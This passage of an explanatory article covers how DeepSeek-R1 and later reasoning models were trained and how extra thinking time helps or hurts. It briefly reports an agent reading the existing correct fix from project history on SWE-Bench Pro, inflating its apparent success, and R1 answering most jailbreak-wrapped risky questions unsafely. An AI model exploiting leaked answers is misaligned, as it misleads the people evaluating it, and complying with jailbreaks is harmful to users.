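| ArenaHard (judged preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek made the cold-start examples from R1-Zero's chains of thought. It sampled multiple chains for each of several thousand questions and kept those that were readable and ended in a correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

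DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, as it found that users prefer reasoning in the first person, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun at all. The company warns that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. DeepSeek also preferred training examples that included reflection and verification, so R1's self-checking is not evidence that this behaviour can emerge without being taught, and only R1-Zero's behaviour is relevant to that claim.

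Dev1 scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, but its IF-Eval score was higher, at 71.7 against 46.6. The paper calls the lower AIME score a partial degradation and attributes it to the small number of examples. However, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model, not R1-Zero, on these examples, so no model lost an ability. Compared with the 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, a few thousand examples raised accuracy by more than 40 points without further reinforcement learning. Dev1 gained much, but not all, of what R1-Zero had learned, and it scored higher than R1-Zero on LiveCodeBench.

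In the second stage, AIME accuracy recovered to 74.0% and both programming contest scores rose. The IF-Eval score barely changed, and the ArenaHard score fell by nearly four points.

For the third stage, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones, dropping any whose chain of thought mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and software engineering. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on both sets to produce Dev3, so Dev3 learned from Dev2 only by imitating its outputs, a form of distillation. It still reached 78.1% on the AIME, four points higher than Dev2. DeepSeek attributes the large gain on Aider-Polyglot to the software engineering examples.

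### What each reward contributed

The second and fourth stages show fairly clearly what the two kinds of reward do. In the second stage, which used only checked answers and the language reward, AIME accuracy rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval by less than 6. When DeepSeek added preference rewards in the fourth stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points, ArenaHard by 16.7 and AIME by 1.7.

The separation is imperfect because rule-based rewards continued throughout the fourth stage. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in that stage, more than in any earlier one, although DeepSeek describes the stage's progress in mathematics and code as marginal. That description is accurate for the AIME. Most of the Codeforces gain probably came from the first 1,300 steps, before the preference rewards began, since too much training on the helpfulness reward lowered Codeforces performance.

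Some of the gain in judged preference may also come from R1 learning what model judges like. The model that labelled comparisons for the helpfulness reward used a prompt in ArenaHard's format, and both preference tests in the table use a version of GPT-4 as the judge. Human votes suggest that this does not explain the whole gain. In late January 2025, after an adjustment for style, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous responses. But those votes were for the finished model, so they do not show how much any one stage of training contributed.

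The fourth stage also rewarded harmless responses, but the benefit is less clear. R1 was still less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the chat model trained from the same base. Without DeepSeek's separate filtering system, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of a set of risky questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the questions were placed in prompts designed to defeat safety training, the figures rose to 85.9% and 36.4%. The safety reward may still have helped, since the paper gives no safety results for the intermediate models.

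In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly reduced programming performance but did not clearly reduce mathematics performance. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on.

Mistral had the same problem and solved it in much the same way. In its early experiments, chains of thought mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated a tenth of the problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the question, reasoning and answer were all in one language. *Magistral* reports that reasoning performance held up. On translated versions of the 2024 AIME, the finished model scored between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish), compared with 73.6% in English. The starting model had shown a similar gap, so the language reward may not be the cause.

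R1-Zero still outscored R1 on a few tests, including GPQA Diamond (75.8 to 71.5) and the Chinese national contest (88.1% to 78.8%). The more human style of reasoning may have lowered R1's scores, which would fit DeepSeek's argument about the limits of imitation. But R1's own training used only about 41,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero, so R1 may have scored lower simply because it was trained less.

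### Replications

Hu and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, set out to repeat the R1-Zero experiment openly. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model on which DeepSeek had run the same kind of training. They used PPO instead of GRPO, with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's version. The difference is a third of a problem, though Hu and colleagues call their result superior. They showed that another team could reach DeepSeek's result with a simpler reward and a different algorithm.

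They also emphasise that they needed only a tenth as many training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 responses, compared with 512 for DeepSeek, and their 1,200-step run generated nearly twice as many responses in total as DeepSeek's.

Like DeepSeek, the researchers looked for signs of reflection, counting responses that contained one of five expressions such as "recheck" or "alternatively". Around step 680, the reward, the average response length and the length of correct reflective responses all began to rise faster. The researchers read outputs from before and after that point and found the reflection more pronounced in the later ones. They say the cause needs further investigation.

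They also found that correct responses containing these expressions were longer than the average response, and connected this with the benefit of more thinking time. A simpler explanation is that longer responses have more chances to contain one of the five expressions.

DeepSeek's first attempts, with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, had failed. The models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve. DeepSeek therefore recommends large base models for such experiments. Hu and colleagues' results partly fit that advice. With the same method, their models scored 1.0% on the AIME at half a billion parameters, 3.5% at 1.5 billion and 17.9% at 7 billion. But size cannot be the only condition, because DeepSeek later trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics to score 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary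 fine-tuned version of that model.

Mistral's flagship reasoning model, Magistral Medium, is a looser replication. *Magistral* says that Mistral trained it "with RL alone", meaning that the model imitated no reasoning traces from an existing reasoning model before reinforcement learning began. However, training started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which was already a chat model. Magistral Medium's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.8% to 73.6%. *Magistral* compares this with 71.0% for R1-Zero, a figure that presumably comes from an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper.

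Mistral also guided the experiment in other ways. In its instructions, it invited the model to think "as casual and as long as you want", and *Magistral* notes that this wording made the responses more varied. Mistral also raised the length at which penalties began from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000, so that responses would keep growing.

Choosing the problems took even more work. Mistral kept 38,000 of about 700,000 mathematics problems. It had a first model attempt each problem 16 times, then removed the problems that the model always failed or nearly always solved. It trained a better model on the remaining problems and used that model to grade the whole collection again, because filtering with the first model alone would have removed many hard but solvable problems. When most of the better model's answers to a problem matched one another but not the answer key, Mistral assumed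 that the key was wrong and dropped the problem.

Mistral also ran a comparison that DeepSeek's paper lacks. It trained the same 24-billion-parameter model by imitating Magistral Medium's reasoning traces, by reinforcement learning alone, and by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Traces, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
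| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (v5) | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

The two methods, each used alone, gave broadly similar results. This conflicts with DeepSeek's finding that smaller models do much better by imitation, and with *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), which found that training on a small number of examples could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model.

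The combination did best on three of the four tests and almost tied for first on GPQA. This is evidence against the idea that supervised traces hurt a model's performance by limiting exploration. The model's responses did vary far less after it had imitated traces, and Mistral loosened the clip on updates to compensate, but starting from traces was still an advantage. The traces came from a stronger model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show whether solutions written by people would work as well.

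### How later models combine the stages

DeepSeek concluded that it needed both reinforcement learning and supervised examples. Without reinforcement learning, the model would not have explored long chains of reasoning much beyond the examples that people could provide. The supervised examples covered tasks without a reliable reward, such as creative writing. Lambert describes the training of most later reasoning models as a rearrangement of the same parts, with far more RLVR than before. The central step is usually either large-scale reinforcement learning or large-scale imitation of a model already trained that way.

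| Model | Training, in order |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base model; RLVR |
| OLMo 2 | Base model; supervised examples; preference training; RLVR |
| R1 | Base model; traces; RLVR; traces and general examples; RLVR with preference rewards near the end |
| Magistral Medium | Chat model; RLVR |
| Magistral Small | Chat model; traces from Magistral Medium; RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think | Base model; traces; preference training; RLVR |

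The order that puts preference training in the middle comes from Lambert and his colleagues' Tülu 3 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes using the same order for OLMo 2, a general-purpose chat model.

Olmo 3 Think, the most fully documented reasoning model, follows the same order. It first imitates long reasoning traces, then trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and finishes with reinforcement learning. The last part of the base model's training also includes traces. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions of the model from every stage. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version used about 200,000 pairs in the preference stage and about 105,000 prompts in reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty.

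DeepSeek used preference training in R1 mostly to make a capable model more helpful, whereas Ettinger and colleagues use it to improve the model's reasoning beyond what imitation achieved and to prepare it for reinforcement learning. They report gains at every stage. This order may also be safer, since the longest optimisation comes last and relies largely on answers that a program can check. However, their reinforcement learning also covers general chat, where there is often no such answer to check.

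The finished 32-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME and 93.8 on IF-Eval. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained only to imitate R1 scored 70.3% and 78.7 in the same comparison. This shows that a model can be good at both mathematics and following instructions. A program can check many instructions, for example by counting sentences or looking for a required word, and Ettinger and colleagues trained one experimental model from the base model on that kind of task alone. R1-Zero's failure on IF-Eval is therefore due more to the problems DeepSeek trained it on than to verifiable rewards in general.

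Reinforcement learning has also taken up more of the schedule. The original Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days, with 47 for the base model and 9 for all later stages. Ettinger and colleagues then extended the reinforcement learning to produce version 3.1. Lambert reports that the project ended with a run of nearly four weeks, though on 220 GPUs instead of the 1,024 available for the original.

DeepSeek used examples from a chat model's training to make its reasoning model more useful. Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary chat version, reverses the usual order by building on a reasoning model. At 7 billion parameters, it starts from the version of Think that has just learned to imitate reasoning traces, then trains on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed.

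Other reports from 2025 suggest that developers have not settled on one recipe. In Lambert's list, Qwen 3 follows a recipe similar to R1's, and LongCat-Flash-Thinking starts with example traces and moves to large-scale reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3 Nano, from December, combines supervised fine-tuning with large-scale reinforcement learning. MiMo-V2-Flash, also from December, extends reinforcement learning to tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

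K2-V2, also from December, used only supervised fine-tuning after its base training. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.4% on the 2024 AIME in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, about two points below Olmo 3.1 Think, which is less than half its size. A developer can evidently score nearly as well on that test without reinforcement learning, at least when good reasoning traces are available.

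## Why more thinking time helps, and when it does not

A model's thinking time is the number of tokens it generates before its final answer. The user's wait also depends on the hardware. At 50 tokens per second, 9,000 tokens take three minutes. R1-Zero's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, and later reasoning models also write long responses.

Thinking for longer is one form of test-time scaling, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines as using extra, controllable computation on a question while the model's parameters stay fixed. The survey reports that smaller models given enough of this computation sometimes outperform much larger ones.

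### One long attempt or many separate ones

A model can also use extra computation to sample many answers to the same question. Majority voting then selects the most common answer, while best-of-n sampling uses a reward model or a verifier to pick the best of n answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these methods parallel because the attempts run independently. They call a single long chain of thought sequential because its later parts can build on its earlier ones. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) uses the term internal scaling for models such as o1 that adjust the length of their reasoning to the difficulty of the question.

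Voting makes a model more likely to return the answer it already gives most often. Suppose a model gets a problem right 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority of five answers is then right 68% of the time, and the majority of several hundred is almost always right. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right one can win with well under half the votes.

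Best-of-n needs only one good attempt. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but something then has to recognise the correct answer. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites Brown and colleagues' finding that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Each further gain of the same size therefore requires multiplying the number of samples by roughly the same factor.

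Developers can combine long chains of reasoning with parallel work. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 uses about as much reasoning effort as the Max setting but works faster by using four subagents.

### Serial work and memory

Most language models, including R1, are transformers, networks built from a fixed stack of layers. To choose the next token, a transformer passes numbers up through the layers, and each layer works on the results of the one below. A layer does many calculations at once, but the number of layers limits how many can be done in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of calculation before its next token, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a long multiplication.

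Writing tokens gets around this limit. A layer can use what the layer below it calculated for earlier tokens, but not what the layers above it calculated, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. After 1,000 tokens of working, the 60-layer model can have done up to 60,000 rounds of calculation in sequence. The text also stores intermediate results.

Parallel sampling does not add serial work. Sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of 16,000, but the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is a sixteenth as long.

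### What the theorems prove

Suppose a model is given the order of five numbered cups in a row and a list of instructions that each rearrange them, and it has to work out the final order. This is easy if the model can write down the order after each instruction, because each step is small. If it has to answer immediately, it must combine all the instructions within its layers. It could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 instructions. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

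Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot solve the problem for lists of every length if it answers at once, but it can if it first writes a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. The impossibility result depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, roughly that some problems can be solved in a number of parallel rounds that grows slowly with the input size, but not in a fixed number of rounds.

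Their more general theorem concerns circuits built from simple logic gates (AND, OR and NOT). If a circuit with T gates can compute something, a transformer can compute it by writing about T tokens. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate, which the model computes by looking up the gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. The number of layers and the number of digits stay fixed, but the vectors that represent each token must grow slowly with the length of the input. The theorem also allows different parameters for each input length, which real models do not have. The alternative to writing out steps is to add layers in proportion, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in its summary of this work.

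Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written tokens. With $n$ for the length of the input, their results are:

| Tokens before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve in parallel |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Slightly more at most; still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
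| Proportional to $n$ | Any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once, including the cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also the route problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in this table depend partly on unproven conjectures of the same kind. The positive results assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to read earlier tokens. In this form, each part of the mechanism gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the others. The positive results also assume small changes to the standard architecture and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text.

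Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cups problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Because worked steps also provide more information during training, the researchers trained a comparison group to predict the same intermediate results at each point of the input, without being able to write them down and read them back. Only the models that wrote the steps solved the task well. On addition modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, shallow models in the comparison group did well on lists of moderate length, though written steps still helped with longer ones.

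The theory also explains why Wei and colleagues saw no benefit when the model wrote a row of dots instead of a chain of thought. A dot carries no intermediate result back to the first layer, so it does not lengthen the sequence of dependent steps.

These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they do not show that training will find them. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a model with dozens of layers might solve short versions of a hard problem without writing out any steps. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical for a large model. The results give a solid reason why written steps can help, but they cannot be used to predict how many more AIME problems a model will solve with twice the thinking time.

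### Finding and repairing errors

The other argument for longer thinking is that it makes solutions more reliable by letting the model check its steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole solution is right 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$). If the model checks every step and repairs four errors out of five, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4% and the success rate rises to 92% ($0.996^{20}$). Checking matters even more in longer solutions. With 200 steps, the success rate is about 2% without checking and 45% with it.

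This calculation assumes that checking never damages a correct step. If checking also spoils 2% of correct steps, the success rate for 20 steps is 62%, lower than without checking. The break-even point is about 1.6% of correct steps spoiled. Whether extra checking helps therefore depends on how well the model can judge its own work. In practice, errors are also not fully independent, because a model that misreads a question may misread it the same way when it checks.

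Muennighoff and colleagues give an example of a model correcting its mistake when made to think longer. Their model counted the letter "r" in "raspberry", found two and tried to finish. They stopped it from finishing and added the word "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and found three.

### Evidence from o1, R1 and s1

OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1 included two graphs of the model's AIME accuracy, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for thinking. Accuracy rose with both, so longer thinking was a second way to improve a model besides training. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, which means each similar gain required multiplying the computation. OpenAI did not say how much computation any point represented.

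DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics contests held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a question like "1+1=?" it used fewer than 100.

These results show that R1 thinks longer on harder problems. They do not show how much the extra thinking helps, because DeepSeek let the model choose how long to think and GPT-4o differs from R1 in many other ways.

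When a model chooses how long to think, comparing its short and long answers can also be misleading about whether more thinking helps. Muennighoff and colleagues resampled answers to AIME problems until every answer fit under a length limit, and accuracy tended to fall as they loosened the limit. They suggest that short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. Trouble during an attempt would then explain both its length and its failure.

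A better test is to change the length of the reasoning directly. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the public model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, then controlled how long it reasoned with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it, so the model had to give its best answer so far. To lengthen the reasoning, they removed that marker whenever the model produced it and usually added "Wait".

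Accuracy rose with the length of the model's reasoning across a wide range of lengths. Forcing the model to continue past the point where it would have stopped raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains had levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and too many continuations could send the model into repetitive loops.

Forcing the model to keep thinking helps only slightly, and the gain appears to depend on the word added to prompt it. After two continuations with "Wait", the model solved one more AIME problem than it did without them. With "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word, it solved no more, and with no added word its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. Cutting the thinking short gives stronger evidence that thinking time helps, because it covers a wider range of thinking lengths and shows that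 the model needed much of the reasoning it normally wrote.

### Learning to use the extra tokens

An ordinary language model gains much less from extra computation. DeepSeek sampled 16 GPT-4o answers to each contest problem and took the most common one. This used more tokens than R1's single chain but hardly improved accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with one answer and 86.7% with voting.

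The comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues is closer because both models had the same starting point. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored 26.7% on the AIME, and voting over as many as 64 of its answers did not match the fine-tuned model's score. Neither experiment forced the untrained model to continue a single chain of reasoning, which would be the most direct test of whether it could use the extra length. In DeepSeek's failed runs with small base models, longer responses became repetitive, which also suggests that extra length alone is not enough.

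A base model has probably had little training in making a useful fresh attempt at a problem, because the solutions in its training data are mostly finished ones that rarely include another attempt after the answer. Reinforcement learning on the final answer provides that training by reinforcing fresh attempts when they lead to more correct answers.

The s1 model learned to use longer thinking without reinforcement learning, just by imitating reasoning traces, though another reasoning model had written them. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would gain more than s1 did from being forced to keep thinking.

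Even a well-trained model benefits from separate attempts, because a single chain of reasoning can get stuck on a wrong idea. In DeepSeek's tests, at least one of R1's 64 answers was correct for 90.0% of the AIME problems. Long chains can also exceed the maximum length of text a model can process. This happened on 12 of the 30 AIME problems when Muennighoff and colleagues prompted their model to use up to 512 steps, and accuracy fell sharply.

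### Effort settings and their cost

Recent models have effort settings that run from none or low up to extra high ("xhigh") or maximum, so researchers can compare different amounts of reasoning by the same model.

Gains from more thinking are often small at the upper effort settings. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 moved from medium to extra-high effort, it gained 1.5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 2.3 on the 2025 AIME, but lost 0.5 on LiveCodeBench. The paper suggests the loss may be due to overthinking, in which extra reasoning introduces false alternatives or makes the model drift from its instructions. However, half a point could easily be noise, and the AIME gain is less than one problem.

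Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on mathematics, science questions and two sets of longer tasks in which the model acts as a software agent. The models often solved more problems overall at higher effort. On GPQA, for example, the model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right. But it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort.

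On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. This is weak evidence that the extra effort hurts, because each task ran only once at each setting. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another set of tasks, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

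The evidence on cost is much clearer. Sun and colleagues compared costs across effort levels on tasks that a model solved at every level, so extra effort could not have solved more of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to existing software projects, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24. On Terminal-Bench, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by three for Claude Sonnet 5. The largest increase for any model and benchmark was 42-fold. Models seem to do more work at higher effort settings even when the task does not require it.

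At higher effort, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more on SWE-Bench Pro because it thought more at each step and also took more steps, with the average rising from 14.7 model calls to 28.4. Each call processes the history of the task again, so costs grow quickly as calls are added. Turning reasoning off can also raise costs by increasing the number of calls. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, which cost 4.6 times as much.

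Higher effort also changed what the agents did. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, agents could find the correct fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of more thinking came from finding the existing fix.

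Sun and colleagues found that models could not reliably choose the right effort setting from a task's description. Starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after an attempt failed a correctness check worked at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. But this method needs a reliable check, and part of its advantage probably comes from giving the model several attempts.

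### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Overthinking an easy question usually only wastes tokens. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for questions where overthinking also leads to wrong answers. The prompt in their simplest task has a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", then up to five pieces of computer code or irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then a question about how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always 2.

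The researchers varied the length of the models' reasoning in two ways. In some tests, they told the model how much to think, using instructions that ranged from "don't think" to "ultrathink" and, for most models, a token budget. In others, they let the model choose how long to reason, took five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.

With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 nearly always answered correctly after short reasoning but was right only about 85% to 90% of the time after long reasoning, in both sets of tests. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but only when the tests left the length up to the model.

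The result for Claude is more convincing because the researchers asked for longer reasoning. R1's longer responses may be the ones in which it had already been distracted, much like the backtracking attempts in the s1 experiment. Claude's reasoning suggests how the failure happens. The model would get distracted, consider the simple answer, and then return to the irrelevant details, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

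OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring these distractions, but it had trouble when the question resembled a famous paradox. In the tests that requested a particular level of effort, it did better when there were more distracting statements. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra statements made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to treat a trivial question as a difficult one.

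In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about them. With longer reasoning, several models relied less on sensible assumptions and more on features that seemed plausible but predicted grades poorly. A few worked examples in the prompt mostly fixed this. On logic puzzles with many connected clues, asking for more reasoning helped some models and had no clear effect on others. When the models chose the length themselves, longer responses were usually less accurate.

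Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, so the results do not show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. The failures also differed between models. On prompts containing computer code, asking for longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 less accurate, but o3's accuracy improved with more reasoning. Still, the results show that extra reasoning can make answers worse as well as more expensive.

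### Missing knowledge

Thinking adds computation but no new information about the world. A model that has learned how to factor an equation can work towards an answer it has never seen, but however long it thinks, it cannot derive the birthplace of a minor painter if it never learned that fact.

DeepSeek's test results fit this distinction. On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base model (79.8% against 39.2%). On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the gap was much smaller (30.1% against 24.9%), and on a Chinese version of that test R1 scored lower than V3 (63.7% against 68.0%). The two models' training also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

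The small gain on SimpleQA is unsurprising because reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has only partly learned. The model can list possible answers, recall related facts and rule out answers that conflict with them. But the same process can produce a detailed argument for a wrong guess. A model that can search the internet can find a missing fact by working longer, but the fact then comes from the search rather than the reasoning.

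### Teaching a model how long to think

Simply telling a model how much to write does not work very well. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model could not keep to a token limit in the prompt because it could not count tokens reliably, even after being trained to. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. A general instruction to think for a short or long time worked better.

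Developers can also include length in the reward. A simple version is

$$R = c - \lambda\,\frac{|o|}{1000}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $|o|$ is the number of tokens, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per thousand tokens. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 and a check takes 2,000 tokens, so it costs 0.04. On an easy problem, where it raises the chance of success from 97% to 98%, it is worth only 0.01, and training discourages it. On a hard problem, where it raises the chance from 30% to 50%, it is worth 0.20, and training favours it.

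With the right penalty, a model could therefore learn to reason longer only on hard problems. If $\lambda$ were 0.15, the penalty for the same check would be 0.30, and training would discourage the check even on the hard problem. Responses would be much shorter on average, and the model would still answer most easy questions correctly, so a developer who tested mainly on easy questions might not notice the drop in accuracy on hard ones.

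Under GRPO, a length penalty favours the shortest response even when every response in the group is wrong. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to correct responses.

A single penalty also sets the same trade-off between tokens and accuracy for every user. Some developers instead train a model to work at several lengths. Lambert's list of reasoning models includes K2-V2, which has three levels of effort, and Llama-Nemotron, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. MiniMax-M1 came in two versions, with thinking budgets of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. DeepSeek expects that R1's token use would differ even more between easy and hard questions if training explicitly accounted for the token budget.

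## Where reflection and self-checking come from

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers in the right format. Even so, the model increasingly went back over its steps, checked its results and tried other methods as training went on. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that such behaviours "appeared to emerge organically". "Emerge" could mean three different things here:

- Untaught: nobody trained the model to reflect, either by example or by reward.
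- New: the model did not reflect before reinforcement learning.
- Sudden: reflection appeared abruptly during training.

These claims can be true or false independently. For example, reinforcement learning could strengthen a habit that the base model learned from its training text. The habit would then predate the reinforcement learning, even if nobody had rewarded it and it spread suddenly.

DeepSeek's case is strongest for the claim that the model was not taught to reflect. The reward did not depend on the content of the chain of thought, the prompt did not mention checking, and DeepSeek used no supervised examples. The paper also describes a "sudden increase" in the word "wait", which suggests that the change was abrupt. It is less clear whether the ability was new. DeepSeek expected unrestricted training to encourage novel reasoning abilities, but also concluded that base models already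 have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

### Reflection in base models

Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection was new in R1-Zero by giving 500 MATH questions, in R1-Zero's prompt format, to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had trained to produce R1-Zero. The base model's responses already contained reflection. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The formula it wrote next, for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows, simplifies to $n(n+1)/2$, which is correct.

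Reflection is hard to count reliably. A keyword search for "check again" also finds solutions that only try the next value of a variable. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a second detector, but it wrongly labelled an ordinary step from one multiple of 4 to the next as reflection. They therefore combined the two methods, and left "wait" off their keyword list because it produced too many false positives. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) kept "wait" on its list, and the word made up about 97% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different amounts of reflection.

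Nearly all the base models that Liu and colleagues tested showed some reflection. Llama models often wrote "think again", while Qwen2.5 models tended to use phrases such as "double-check". Liu and colleagues suspect that these differences in wording come from the training text. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have increased an existing behaviour.

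DeepSeek's description of its training data supports this. The company says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding model-generated text. But the data included so much mathematics and code that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", and some web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure lets the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the good ones. This is close to what critics of the "aha moment" say, although DeepSeek does not report how much of the text contained reflection.

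Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* version of the paper, gives a similar explanation in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. In his view, the method worked because the base model already guessed well. If a correct answer is among its 15 or so guesses, training can make that answer the most likely one.

Kambhampati also doubts that a reward for the answer can teach a model anything about the process, since it rewards the dead ends in a successful response along with the useful steps. It does reward both in a single response, but averaged over many responses, it still favours the steps that help.

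### The history of "wait"

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and counted the word per 1,000 tokens. These are some of their results, before and after each kind of training:

| Model | Training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
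| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
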